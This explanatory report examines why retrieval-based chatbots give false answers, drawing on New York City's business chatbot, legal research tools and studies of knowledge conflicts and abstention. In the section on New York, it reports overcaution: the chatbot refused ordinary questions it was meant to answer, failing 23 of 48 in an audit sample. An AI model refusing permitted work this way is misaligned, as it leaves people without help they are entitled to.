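*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains both kinds of error with a simple probabilistic model. A prompt contains cues, which the paper calls keys, and each key suggests a task to work out. In the car wash question, "50 metres" suggests choosing transport by distance, and "car wash" suggests checking what the errand requires. Each pairing of a key and a task forms a path to an answer, and the language model's reply depends on the weight it gives each path.

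Let π_s be the frequency in the training text of the shortcut path, the one that leads to the tempting answer, and π_c the frequency of the path that respects the stated condition. Let q_s and q_c be the probabilities with which each path, once chosen, produces its own answer. Under the paper's assumptions,

P(tempting answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (π_s / π_c) · (q_s / q_c)

The symbol ≳ means "at least about". Suppose that the training text connects short distances with walking nine times as often as it connects car washes with bringing the car. If both paths are equally likely to produce their answers, the odds are 9 to 1 and the model recommends walking about 90% of the time. The condition is in the prompt, but it has too little weight to change the answer.

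The result depends on the strong assumption that the prompt activates the two paths but does not shift the balance between them. Suppose instead that the words "car wash" made the correct path 20 times more likely relative to the other. The odds would then be 9 to 20, and the model would give the right answer about 69% of the time.

Language models do use the details of a prompt, and all four models answered most of the 500 questions correctly. In those cases, either the prompt shifted the balance or the shortcut was not the more common path. The researchers accept that the assumption holds best when the two cues rarely appeared together in training. If a model was trained on many texts in which a condition overrides a habit, it can learn to give the condition more weight. They also show that a model can still take the shortcut when the prompt does shift the balance, if the shortcut is common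 enough and the shift is limited.

Nobody outside the developers can count how often each path occurs in the training text, so the explanation remains untested. It is still useful for thinking about unusual rules. A model has probably been trained on many return policies that give members a longer period, so it may handle that exception well. If a shop gave members a shorter period, the training text would have included few similar cases, and the model would be more likely to follow the common pattern instead of the shop's rule.

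### Documents that contradict what a model learned

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested whether models rely on a document or on what they learned in training when the two disagree. They took passages that answered a factual question and replaced the answer with another name of the same kind. A model that relied on the passage would give the new name, but the models often gave the original answer, which no longer appeared in the passage. Larger models did this more often. Training on altered passages greatly reduced the problem.

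Those models were small and specialised by current standards. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, studied chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked a model a question, recorded its answer, then gave it evidence for a different one. Whether the model changed its answer depended largely on how that evidence was written. It tended to keep its answer if the researchers had only swapped a name in an existing text, but usually accepted the new one if a passage argued for it coherently. When given evidence for both answers, the models favoured the one that matched their memory.

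That last result matters for a shop whose old and new return terms are both in the model's context. The old page gives 30 days, which is also what the model learned from other shops, so its training supports the wrong page. The experiments used general facts and older models, and a current model might identify which page is newer.

### When the document is wrong

A model that always followed its documents would never override the shop's current terms, but it would also repeat every mistake in them. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this risk with more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. They altered the right answer in the document accompanying each question, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and gave the question and document to six leading models of the time. Models that had answered correctly without the document adopted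 its false answer more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was implausible or when they had been confident in their own.

What a model learned in training can therefore protect against some errors. If a typing mistake in a document makes a drug dose a hundred times too large, a model that has learned the usual dose may detect it. Telling the model to rely only on the document would weaken that protection.

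The same protection helps little with an arbitrary rule. Suppose somebody at the shop types 12 days instead of 21. Both are possible return limits, and the model hasn't reliably learned the right one. Most shops allow 30 days, but that is a reason to doubt 21 as well as 12. Training on general text would likewise not have helped a model spot the mistake in Air Canada's 90-day rule.

An organisation will usually do best to have the model follow the current document on its rules, because what the model remembers doesn't determine what those rules are. The organisation then has to keep that document correct. It can also tell the model to pass a question to an employee when two documents disagree.

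## New York City's business chatbot and the steps of retrieval

On October 16, 2023, New York City launched a website for business owners, with a chatbot to answer questions about permits, taxes and regulations. The bot ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The bot therefore seemed to have a large supply of official text about the rules, which Cursor's bot probably lacked. It still told business owners that several illegal practices were allowed.

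### What the bot told businesses

In March 2024 the nonprofit news organisation The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY tested the bot with questions that a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. They published the results in The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, and other outlets soon ran their own tests. The table compares three of the bot's answers with the actual rules.

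| Subject of the question | The bot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether landlords must accept tenants on rental assistance | "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." | Landlords may not reject tenants because of a lawful source of income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Whether a restaurant can refuse cash | "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free" | Businesses have had to accept cash since November 2020 |
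| The minimum wage | $15 an hour | $16 an hour from the start of 2024 |

Quartz quoted the answer about rental assistance and noted that the rule dates from 2008. The wage answer comes from a test by Entrepreneur, which also got wrong answers about other rules that had changed that year. The bot also wrongly told The Markup that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Employers can, however, sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage.

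The bot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff asked the same question, it told all of them the opposite. If both answers had been equally likely, ten wrong answers in a row would occur only about once in a thousand sets of ten, so the bot was much more likely to give the wrong answer.

That same month, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* quotes the remark from a recording. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the bot online as a pilot. The city added a warning to the bot's page against relying on its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked whether it could use the bot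 for professional business advice, the bot answered yes. The warning was apparently not in the bot's context.

The city also changed the bot itself in 2024. The city's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists adjustments to the bot's instructions and settings in April and newer OpenAI models in May and June. At a public hearing transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, said that the bot now turned away questions outside its purpose.

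The chatbot also refused to answer questions it was meant to handle. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it had refused questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance, on the grounds that it had information only about city government. In a sample of 48 questions that it should have answered, it failed to answer 23.

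The city and the comptroller disagreed about how accurate the bot was. The city's technology office reported over 95% accuracy and "nearly zero hallucinations". The comptroller replied that the office had divided by the number of recorded answers instead of the number of questions asked, and that dividing by questions gave 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. They also disagreed about complaints. People asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The negative ratings were 71% of all ratings but only about 2% of the number of questions. Neither percentage is an error rate, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, and a user who receives a plausible false rule may not realise it is false.

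Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### What the bot drew on

The city described the bot's sources several times, but never in much detail. In a 2024 notice on the bot's page, the city said that the bot used information from the Department of Small Business Services. The technology office gave a fuller account in December 2025, in a reply attached to the New York City Comptroller's audit. It said that the bot at first used content from the MyCity Business website, which covered how to open and run various kinds of small business, local taxes, registration, licences, training programmes and other city support. In March 2025 the city added articles from 311, its general information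 service.

The bot probably used retrieval. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) describes the bot's output as text "with references" based on the city's information, and the auditors wrote that the office kept updating the data behind it. But Fraser told the hearing that the city updated its models only with content it wanted them to learn, which sounds more like training. When a council member asked at another hearing whether the bot had access to changes in city policy, Alex Foard, who spoke for the technology office, could not say which data it used, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024).

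### From a web page to an answer

*Money Information Centre Chatbot*, Leeds City Council's official description of its bot in Britain, sets out a typical form of retrieval. New York's system may have differed in its details, but its errors help show what can go wrong at each step.

First, a program copies the organisation's pages and splits them into passages, often of a few hundred words. Later steps cannot retrieve a page that the program did not copy. New York's cash rule appears among the city's consumer and worker protection policies, so a collection built from the small business department's pages might not have included it.

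Splitting documents into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. For example, one passage might contain the ban on rejecting tenants with vouchers, and the next only the exception for small buildings. If the search returned just the second, the model could easily generate the answer that landlords may refuse vouchers.

Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model is a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A database stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector too.

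The search then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This score measures similarity of meaning and doesn't reflect whether a passage is still in force. A page that gives last year's minimum wage matches a question about the minimum wage just as well as the current page does, and may rank above it.

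Small changes in a question's wording can change the ranking. New York's auditors got no useful answer when they asked about a summer camp "for kid 5 year old", but a detailed one when they wrote "for 5 year old kid". Even "NYC" and "nyc" led to different answers. Two wordings of a question have slightly different vectors, so the search may have found different passages. The filter for questions outside the bot's purpose or the model's random choice of words could also have caused the difference.

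The software puts the highest-ranked passages into the context, along with the organisation's instructions and the user's question. If it takes five passages and the right one ranks sixth, the right one never reaches the model. Taking more passages reduces that risk but adds irrelevant or contradictory text. The banking agents in τ³-Bench did worse with all 698 documents in their context than when they searched for what they needed.

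The model then writes an answer from the context and its weights. It may override the rule it has been given, as some models did in the experiments with altered documents. A passage may also be relevant without answering the question. For example, a passage explaining that employers can count tips towards the minimum wage doesn't establish whether they may keep those tips. A model that treats it as an answer could give the false reply that The Markup received.

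Finally, many systems add links to the passages they used so that users can check the answer. The Markup found that New York's bot often gave no links, even though the city advised users to check its answers that way. Air Canada's chatbot did give a link, but the page contradicted its reply.

### Which step failed in New York

The city published no diagnosis, so nobody outside knows which step failed. Allen (2024), in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, reported for Reuters that neither Microsoft nor City Hall would answer questions about the cause. Fraser came closest to an explanation by noting that the first version used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For 2024, the city listed changes to the model, its instructions and its settings, but did not mention correcting or adding documents. The city may have traced the errors to the model, or it may have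 started with what was easiest to change.

A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was working with the city to keep the chatbot's answers "grounded on the city's official documentation" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). This suggests that the answers did not always follow the documents. The model may have ignored passages it had, or the search may have found nothing useful.

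The errors may have different causes. No federal law requires private businesses in the United States to accept cash, so a model without New York's rule would probably answer that a restaurant can refuse it. This would be a confabulation based on common practice, like "30 days" for a shop's return limit. The $15 wage was correct until the end of 2023, so it could have come from an old city page or from the weights of GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in 2021. The answer about tips is harder to explain by common practice, because federal law also forbids employers from keeping them.

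The saved context for each reply would narrow down the cause. Knowing the cause matters because replacing the model can hide a fault in the documents. A newer model might have learned the $16 wage in training and answered correctly even if the city's page was missing or out of date. The error would then seem fixed until the wage next rose.

### The shop's old page

The shop from the earlier examples has changed its return limit from 30 days to 21, or 45 for members. Its new terms are online, but so is an old help page. The old page reads, "How long do I have to return something? You have 30 days." The new terms read, "The return period is 21 days from purchase. For members it is 45 days." The retrieval program has copied both pages.

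A customer asks how long they have to return a coat. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), the old page's is (0.6, 0.8) and the new terms' is (1, 0). Each has a length of 1, so the similarities are

- old page: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- new terms: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

The old page ranks first, perhaps because it is worded the way customers ask. If the software supplies only the top passage, the model answers "30 days" and links to the shop's website. A careful customer who follows the link will find the same figure, so the link makes the error more convincing.

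If the software supplies both passages, the model may still choose 30 days, because that figure matches the terms of other shops in its training data. A date on the new terms would give it a good reason to use them instead.

Splitting could cause a different error if the sentence about members ends up in a passage of its own. That passage reads "For members it is 45 days" and doesn't mention returns. A search for return limits may miss it, and a member who asks on day 30 will then hear that it is too late.

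The shop can fix all of this without changing the model. It can delete the old page and then rebuild the search database, which holds its own copies of the text and could keep returning the deleted page until it is rebuilt. If the shop needs to keep old terms for past purchases, it can store the dates when each version applied and have the software exclude versions that don't apply before ranking. To protect the exception, it can keep both limits in one passage, or repeat the heading "Returns" at the start of each passage about them.

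### How the error rates combine

Even a fairly good search combined with a fairly good model makes a noticeable number of errors. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model uses the passage correctly in 95% of those cases. The share of correct answers is then 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

Out of 1,000 questions, the chatbot answers 855 correctly. For 100 the model never receives the right passage, and for 45 it receives the passage but misuses it. This assumes that the model never guesses a rule correctly. If the chatbot always answers, it gives 145 false answers. If it abstains on 80 of the 100 questions for which it lacks the passage, it gives 65 false answers and still answers 855 correctly.

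The company can measure the two rates separately. It can collect a few hundred real questions, note which passage answers each one, and count how often the search finds that passage. It can then give the model the right passages directly, as Shi and colleagues did with the bank's documents, and count how often the model answers correctly. In this example, raising the search rate to 98% would bring correct answers to 93.1%, and raising the model's rate to 98% would bring them only to 88.2%, so the company should work on the search first.

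### When the retrieved text does not settle the question

In *Sufficient Context*, a paper from Google and two American universities, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied, among other questions, whether a model abstains when the search fails. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definitive answer to the question. A text can be closely related to the question and still be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

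The researchers used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge whether each context was sufficient. It agreed with human judgements on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then gave several models of the time about 1,450 questions from three standard tests, along with source texts. Some questions required combining facts from up to four passages. In one test, more than half of the contexts were insufficient, although the source texts came with the test.

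Supplying text made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without any text and on 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. The text allowed the models to answer more questions correctly, but when it was insufficient, they often gave a false answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. Even with sufficient text, the models usually answered falsely more often than they abstained.

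The models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They had learned many of the answers in training, and other questions were easy to guess, such as those with a yes or no answer. In some cases the context supplied one missing fact and the model had learned the rest in training.

An organisation's own rules offer fewer such chances. A model might correctly guess whether a customer can return a coat on day 25, because the answer is either yes or no, but it is unlikely to guess that the return period is 21 days. Insufficient text is therefore a stronger reason to abstain in a support chatbot than it was in these tests.

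Joren and colleagues let the models answer some questions without sufficient context, because the models were often right even then. To decide when the system should abstain, they used a simple statistical formula that predicted the risk of a hallucination from the model's own estimate that its answer was correct and a smaller model's judgement of whether the context was sufficient. The system abstained if the predicted risk was too high.

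This method raised the share of correct answers among the questions the models answered by 2–10%. In one test, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, the gain over using the model's confidence alone was more than 5%. In another test, the smaller Gemma 27B was right only 18.4% of the time, and the judgement about context added nothing. The researchers also tried fine-tuning models on examples whose answer was "I don't know", but those models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

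These models all date from 2024, and current ones differ widely in how readily they decline to answer, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The distinction between a failed search and a misused passage still applies.

### Why an outdated page can pass the check

A context can be sufficient and still be wrong. Joren and colleagues intended this, because a system answering a customer has no correct answer to compare against and can only judge whether the text would support some plausible answer. The shop's old help page supports the false answer "30 days", so a check for sufficient context would let it through.

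The check works better if the search returns both of the shop's pages. Their definition counts a contradictory context as insufficient unless something in it resolves the contradiction, so undated pages giving 30 and 21 days should make the system more likely to abstain. Retrieving a few extra passages can therefore help even when the top one seems to answer the question, because they may expose a conflict. If the new terms were dated, the context would be sufficient again and the chatbot could give the right limit.

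An outdated page also increases the number of false answers. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 cases where the search misses the current terms, it returns the old page, and in the other 60 it finds nothing useful. If the chatbot abstains on 80% of those 60, it gives 12 false answers. Adding the 40 from the old page and the 45 from misusing the right passage brings the total to 97 instead of 65. Deleting the old page would turn the 40 into correct answers or failed searches, and the chatbot would abstain on most of the failed searches.

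## Legal research tools: how much retrieval reduced false answers

Legal research companies have far larger collections than the few thousand web pages New York City's chatbot could search, and they mark which court decisions are no longer good law. Two of them, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), dominate the American market. Both launched retrieval-based chatbots in late 2023 and early 2024. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations".

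*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study first released in May 2024, compared three of these products with GPT-4, which answered without retrieving documents. The products gave fewer false answers than GPT-4, but far more than their advertising suggested. Some of the reduction came from the products declining to answer.

### The questions and the grading

The researchers assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024. They had tried only one of them on a tool before that date, so they could not pick questions that they already knew a product would get wrong. The questions were of four kinds:

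- 80 general research questions, including some from practice papers for the bar exam
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or the date, for example because courts disagree or the law has recently changed
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion

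GPT-4's instructions were to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This made its answers easier to compare with those of the research tools, but it also discouraged GPT-4 from declining to answer. GPT-4 might have hallucinated less with other instructions.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the citations in the correct answers. A grounded answer cites sources that support its main claims, a misgrounded one cites a source that does not support them or does not apply, and an ungrounded one leaves a main claim without a citation. The table shows how these grades apply to answers about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

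| Answer | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

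An answer is a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A single false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if the statement has little to do with the question. To check the grading, another person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades, and the two sets of grades matched for 85.4% of them.

Magesh and colleagues define "grounded" more strictly than most computer scientists do, because they judge the search and the model together. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model reports it faithfully, they call the answer misgrounded, though a computer scientist might call it grounded.

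### How often each tool hallucinated

The percentages in the table come from the study's counts of answers. The last column gives the share of answers that were hallucinations, excluding incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
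| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI hallucinated less than half as often as GPT-4 and answered more questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only because it left so many questions without a complete answer. When it did give a complete answer, that answer was about as likely to be false as GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool, which seems to have run on GPT-4, hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall but answered fewer questions accurately.

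The comparison shows that one product can hallucinate twice as often as another even when both search a very large legal collection. It can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the vendors published little about their models or instructions.

Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to include a false statement, but length probably doesn't explain the whole difference in hallucination rates. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31% of its complete answers would have been hallucinations, rather than the actual 44%.

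The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could look for likely causes of each hallucination, and some had more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Errors in reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. In one, Westlaw's tool retrieved a passage describing what a defendant had announced and reported it as the court's decision. Lexis+ AI would probably have improved more with better search, while Westlaw's tool would probably have improved more with more accurate interpretation of the retrieved text.

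### Well-known rules and local rules

Twenty of the study's questions asked for well-established legal rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use. GPT-4 hallucinated on only one, probably because textbooks and websites repeat these rules so often. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none and Westlaw's tool on nine.

Another ten questions were about the local rules of particular federal courts, all on points where those rules differ from the national ones. One was how many days' notice a party must give the other side before serving a certain subpoena in a federal court in Indiana. These are an organisation's own rules, like a shop's refund period.

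| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 4 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-4 gave a false answer to six of the ten questions and declined none. Lexis+ AI made no false statements, so retrieval can work very well for this kind of rule. But the results for the two Thomson Reuters products show that retrieval does not guarantee such accuracy. Ten questions is also a very small sample. A tool with a true hallucination rate of 26% would produce no hallucinations on ten questions about 5% of the time.

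### Real cases that do not support the answer

In one answer about searches of vehicles, Lexis+ AI stated that if a driver can't produce identification, the police may search places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described a California case, *Arturo D.*, in which the court had allowed such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case on the same subject, but it overturned *Arturo D.*

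The *Lopez* error is harder to catch than an invented case, which a lawyer would look up and not find. *Lopez* is a genuine decision about searching a car for identification, so the citation would seem to confirm the answer until the lawyer read the decision and saw that it had rejected the rule. A program that checks only whether cited cases exist would also accept the citation.

The study grades this answer as incorrect because the rule it states is no longer the law. If the rule had been right and only the citation wrong, the answer would have been graded as misgrounded. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study, suggests that misgrounding may be "more pernicious than the outright invention of legal cases", because users may trust a source too much when it looks authoritative.

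The shop could have the same problem after changing its return limit. Suppose its new page begins, "Our 30-day return period has ended. The limit is now 21 days." A model could answer "30 days", based on the first sentence, and link to the page. The link would work and the page would be current, but the answer would be wrong.

Some safeguards may make false statements harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, readers saw the false statement without the citation that could have warned them the case had been overruled.

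### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and articles by the company's own lawyers, was not meant for research into statutes and court decisions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes how the two tools responded when asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI made up a reason. Westlaw's main tool, tested by a law firm's chief knowledge officer, correctly replied that Ginsburg had not dissented.

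Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its main tool. The company then provided access, and the researchers added the tool to the study within days. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the main tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters then published a reply by Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, who objected that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never asked. In the company's own tests on typical questions, the tool was about 90% accurate. Dahn did not publish the questions or the individual results, so outsiders could not check the figure.

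Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions don't represent everyday use. They wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination, and only the vendors know what customers usually ask. The study's counts allow a rough test of the objection. Without the questions that have false premises and those about simple facts, which are perhaps the least typical, the hallucination rate of Westlaw's tool rises from 33% to 37%, so the trick questions clearly did not cause the poor result. The remaining 150 questions may still be harder than average, so this doesn't disprove the company's 90% figure.

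LexisNexis objected to the study's timing and its definition of hallucination. It told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. The study's findings do not cover the upgraded version. The researchers defend their definition by pointing out that a tool could link every answer to the same famous case and still have "hallucination-free" citations in the company's sense. The company's promise could be literally true of the answer about *Lopez*, but it would be of little use to a lawyer.

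### Tests of newer tools

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the results because all of these products are now old. It also names two later products that the study did not cover, LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both from 2025.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three newer legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and Vals AI collected the AI answers in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

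These scores measure accuracy, not how often the tools hallucinated. Graders could give partial credit, so 80% accuracy doesn't mean that 20% of the answers contained a false statement, and the scores can't be compared directly with Stanford's. The general model had no documents in 2024, but by 2025 ChatGPT had retrieval too, because it searched the web by default, and its accuracy matched that of the specialised tools.

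The specialised tools still cited better sources, with an average score of 76% compared with ChatGPT's 70%. ChatGPT did better only on questions that required the latest information. The legal tools often searched only their own databases, which keeps out unreliable pages but can leave out recent changes. When ChatGPT could not find a particular law or judgment, it often reported this and then answered from its training, which sometimes earned it points.

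The vendors in the test may not be typical. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. One or more of the remaining companies were also customers of Vals AI.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students did legal tasks with Vincent AI, which uses retrieval, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks. Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to the students' work, while the assignments completed with o1-preview contained 11, according to a passage quoted in *Ready for Primetime* by vLex, which makes Vincent AI. This is some evidence that retrieval reduces hallucinations,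 but the trial measured what students handed in, and they may have corrected some of the tools' errors. The tools also differed in more than retrieval.

It is less clear whether newer general models invent fewer citations. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a fairly consistent improvement with each generation. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no consistent decline in invented citations. In that research, GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.1, but the result is a reason to measure how often a new model invents citations instead of assuming it has improved.

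### Whether the results apply outside law

Legal questions are harder than most questions about a shop's terms. Judges develop the law over many opinions, so an answer may require several documents, and sometimes no document settles the question. Magesh and colleagues also point out that a passage can closely match a question and still not apply, because it concerns another state, an earlier period or a special condition. A shop can decide what its return limits mean and put them in one paragraph. It should be able to get a lower error rate than the legal tools did if its collection of documents is short and current.

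A large organisation's documents can pose the same difficulties as the law, on a smaller scale. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source supports it for the relevant place, date, court and stage of the case. The equivalent check for a claim about a refund would cover the branch, the date of purchase and whether the customer is a member.

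Other benchmarks give the model a document directly, so they measure faithfulness without the risk of a failed search. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding supplies a long document with a request, and several language models judge whether the document supports the whole reply. FaithEval, by researchers at Salesforce, uses passages that lack the answer, contradict each other or contradict common knowledge. Passages that contradict common knowledge are the most relevant to a shop whose limit differs from everyone else's. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. Its rankings are not independent, because Vectara sells retrieval software and grades the summaries with its own model.

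None of these benchmarks tests an organisation's search or whether its documents are up to date. It is unclear whether the *Lopez* error came from the search or the model, because the tools did not show exactly which passages the model received.

### Choosing the most consistent answer

Organisations can also check an answer after a model has written it. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Meta uses to help its staff interpret regulations. Several models each write several answers, and a program picks the one most similar to the others. The method relies on invented answers varying more than correct ones, as does Kalai and colleagues' check, in which a model answers twice.

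For each pair of answers, the program calculates a similarity score:

U(a, b) = α · cos(a, b) + (1 − α) · ROUGE-L(a, b)

The first term compares meanings, using the cosine similarity of the two answers' vectors. ROUGE-L compares wording by finding the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order. Meta set the weight α to 0.65. The program selects the answer with the highest average score, or abstains if that average is below a threshold, which Meta set at 0.8.

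The researchers tested the method on public benchmarks, with eight answers per question from two models and no option to abstain. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, selecting one of the eight answers raised the share that were true and informative from 69.5%, for a single answer, to 80.3%. On questions about the meaning of contract clauses, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 54.2%. A selector that picked a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 69.7%, because none of the eight answers was right for the other 30% of questions.

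At Meta, four models each wrote four answers. In a blind comparison, legal experts preferred the selected answer to a human draft in 30 of 37 cases. The selected answers contradicted the regulation 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the human drafts, but they included more references without a source (25.2% compared with 12.4%). The experts saw isolated passages, which put the human drafts at a disadvantage because lawyers usually define a term only once. The sample was also small, and most of the researchers' evidence about real use comes from their own employer.

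The main limit is that the answers may share an error. Suppose there are K models with M answers each, and ρ is the correlation between errors from the same model. The number of independent answers that would give the same protection is

N_eff = K · M / (1 + (M − 1) · ρ)

With four models, four answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 16 answers are equivalent to only 6.4 independent ones. Unlimited answers from the same four models would be equivalent to only eight. Fang and colleagues estimate that, in an example with a 10% error rate, this correlation raises the chance of accepting a false answer from about 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 10,000.

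The formula is valid only if different models make independent errors. That is doubtful for an organisation's own rules, because all the models may have learned the usual 30 days. Suppose four out of five answers are "30 days" and one is the correct "21 days", and that a pair of identical answers scores 1 and a pair of different answers scores 0.7. Counting each answer's match with itself, each "30 days" answer averages 0.94 and "21 days" averages 0.76. The program therefore selects the false answer, which easily passes Meta's threshold.

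### Checking an answer against its source

Comparing an answer with the document it cites can catch an error that all the models share. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI systems can do this for legal briefs. They found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number was growing each year. They then inserted the same kinds of errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked five models to find them.

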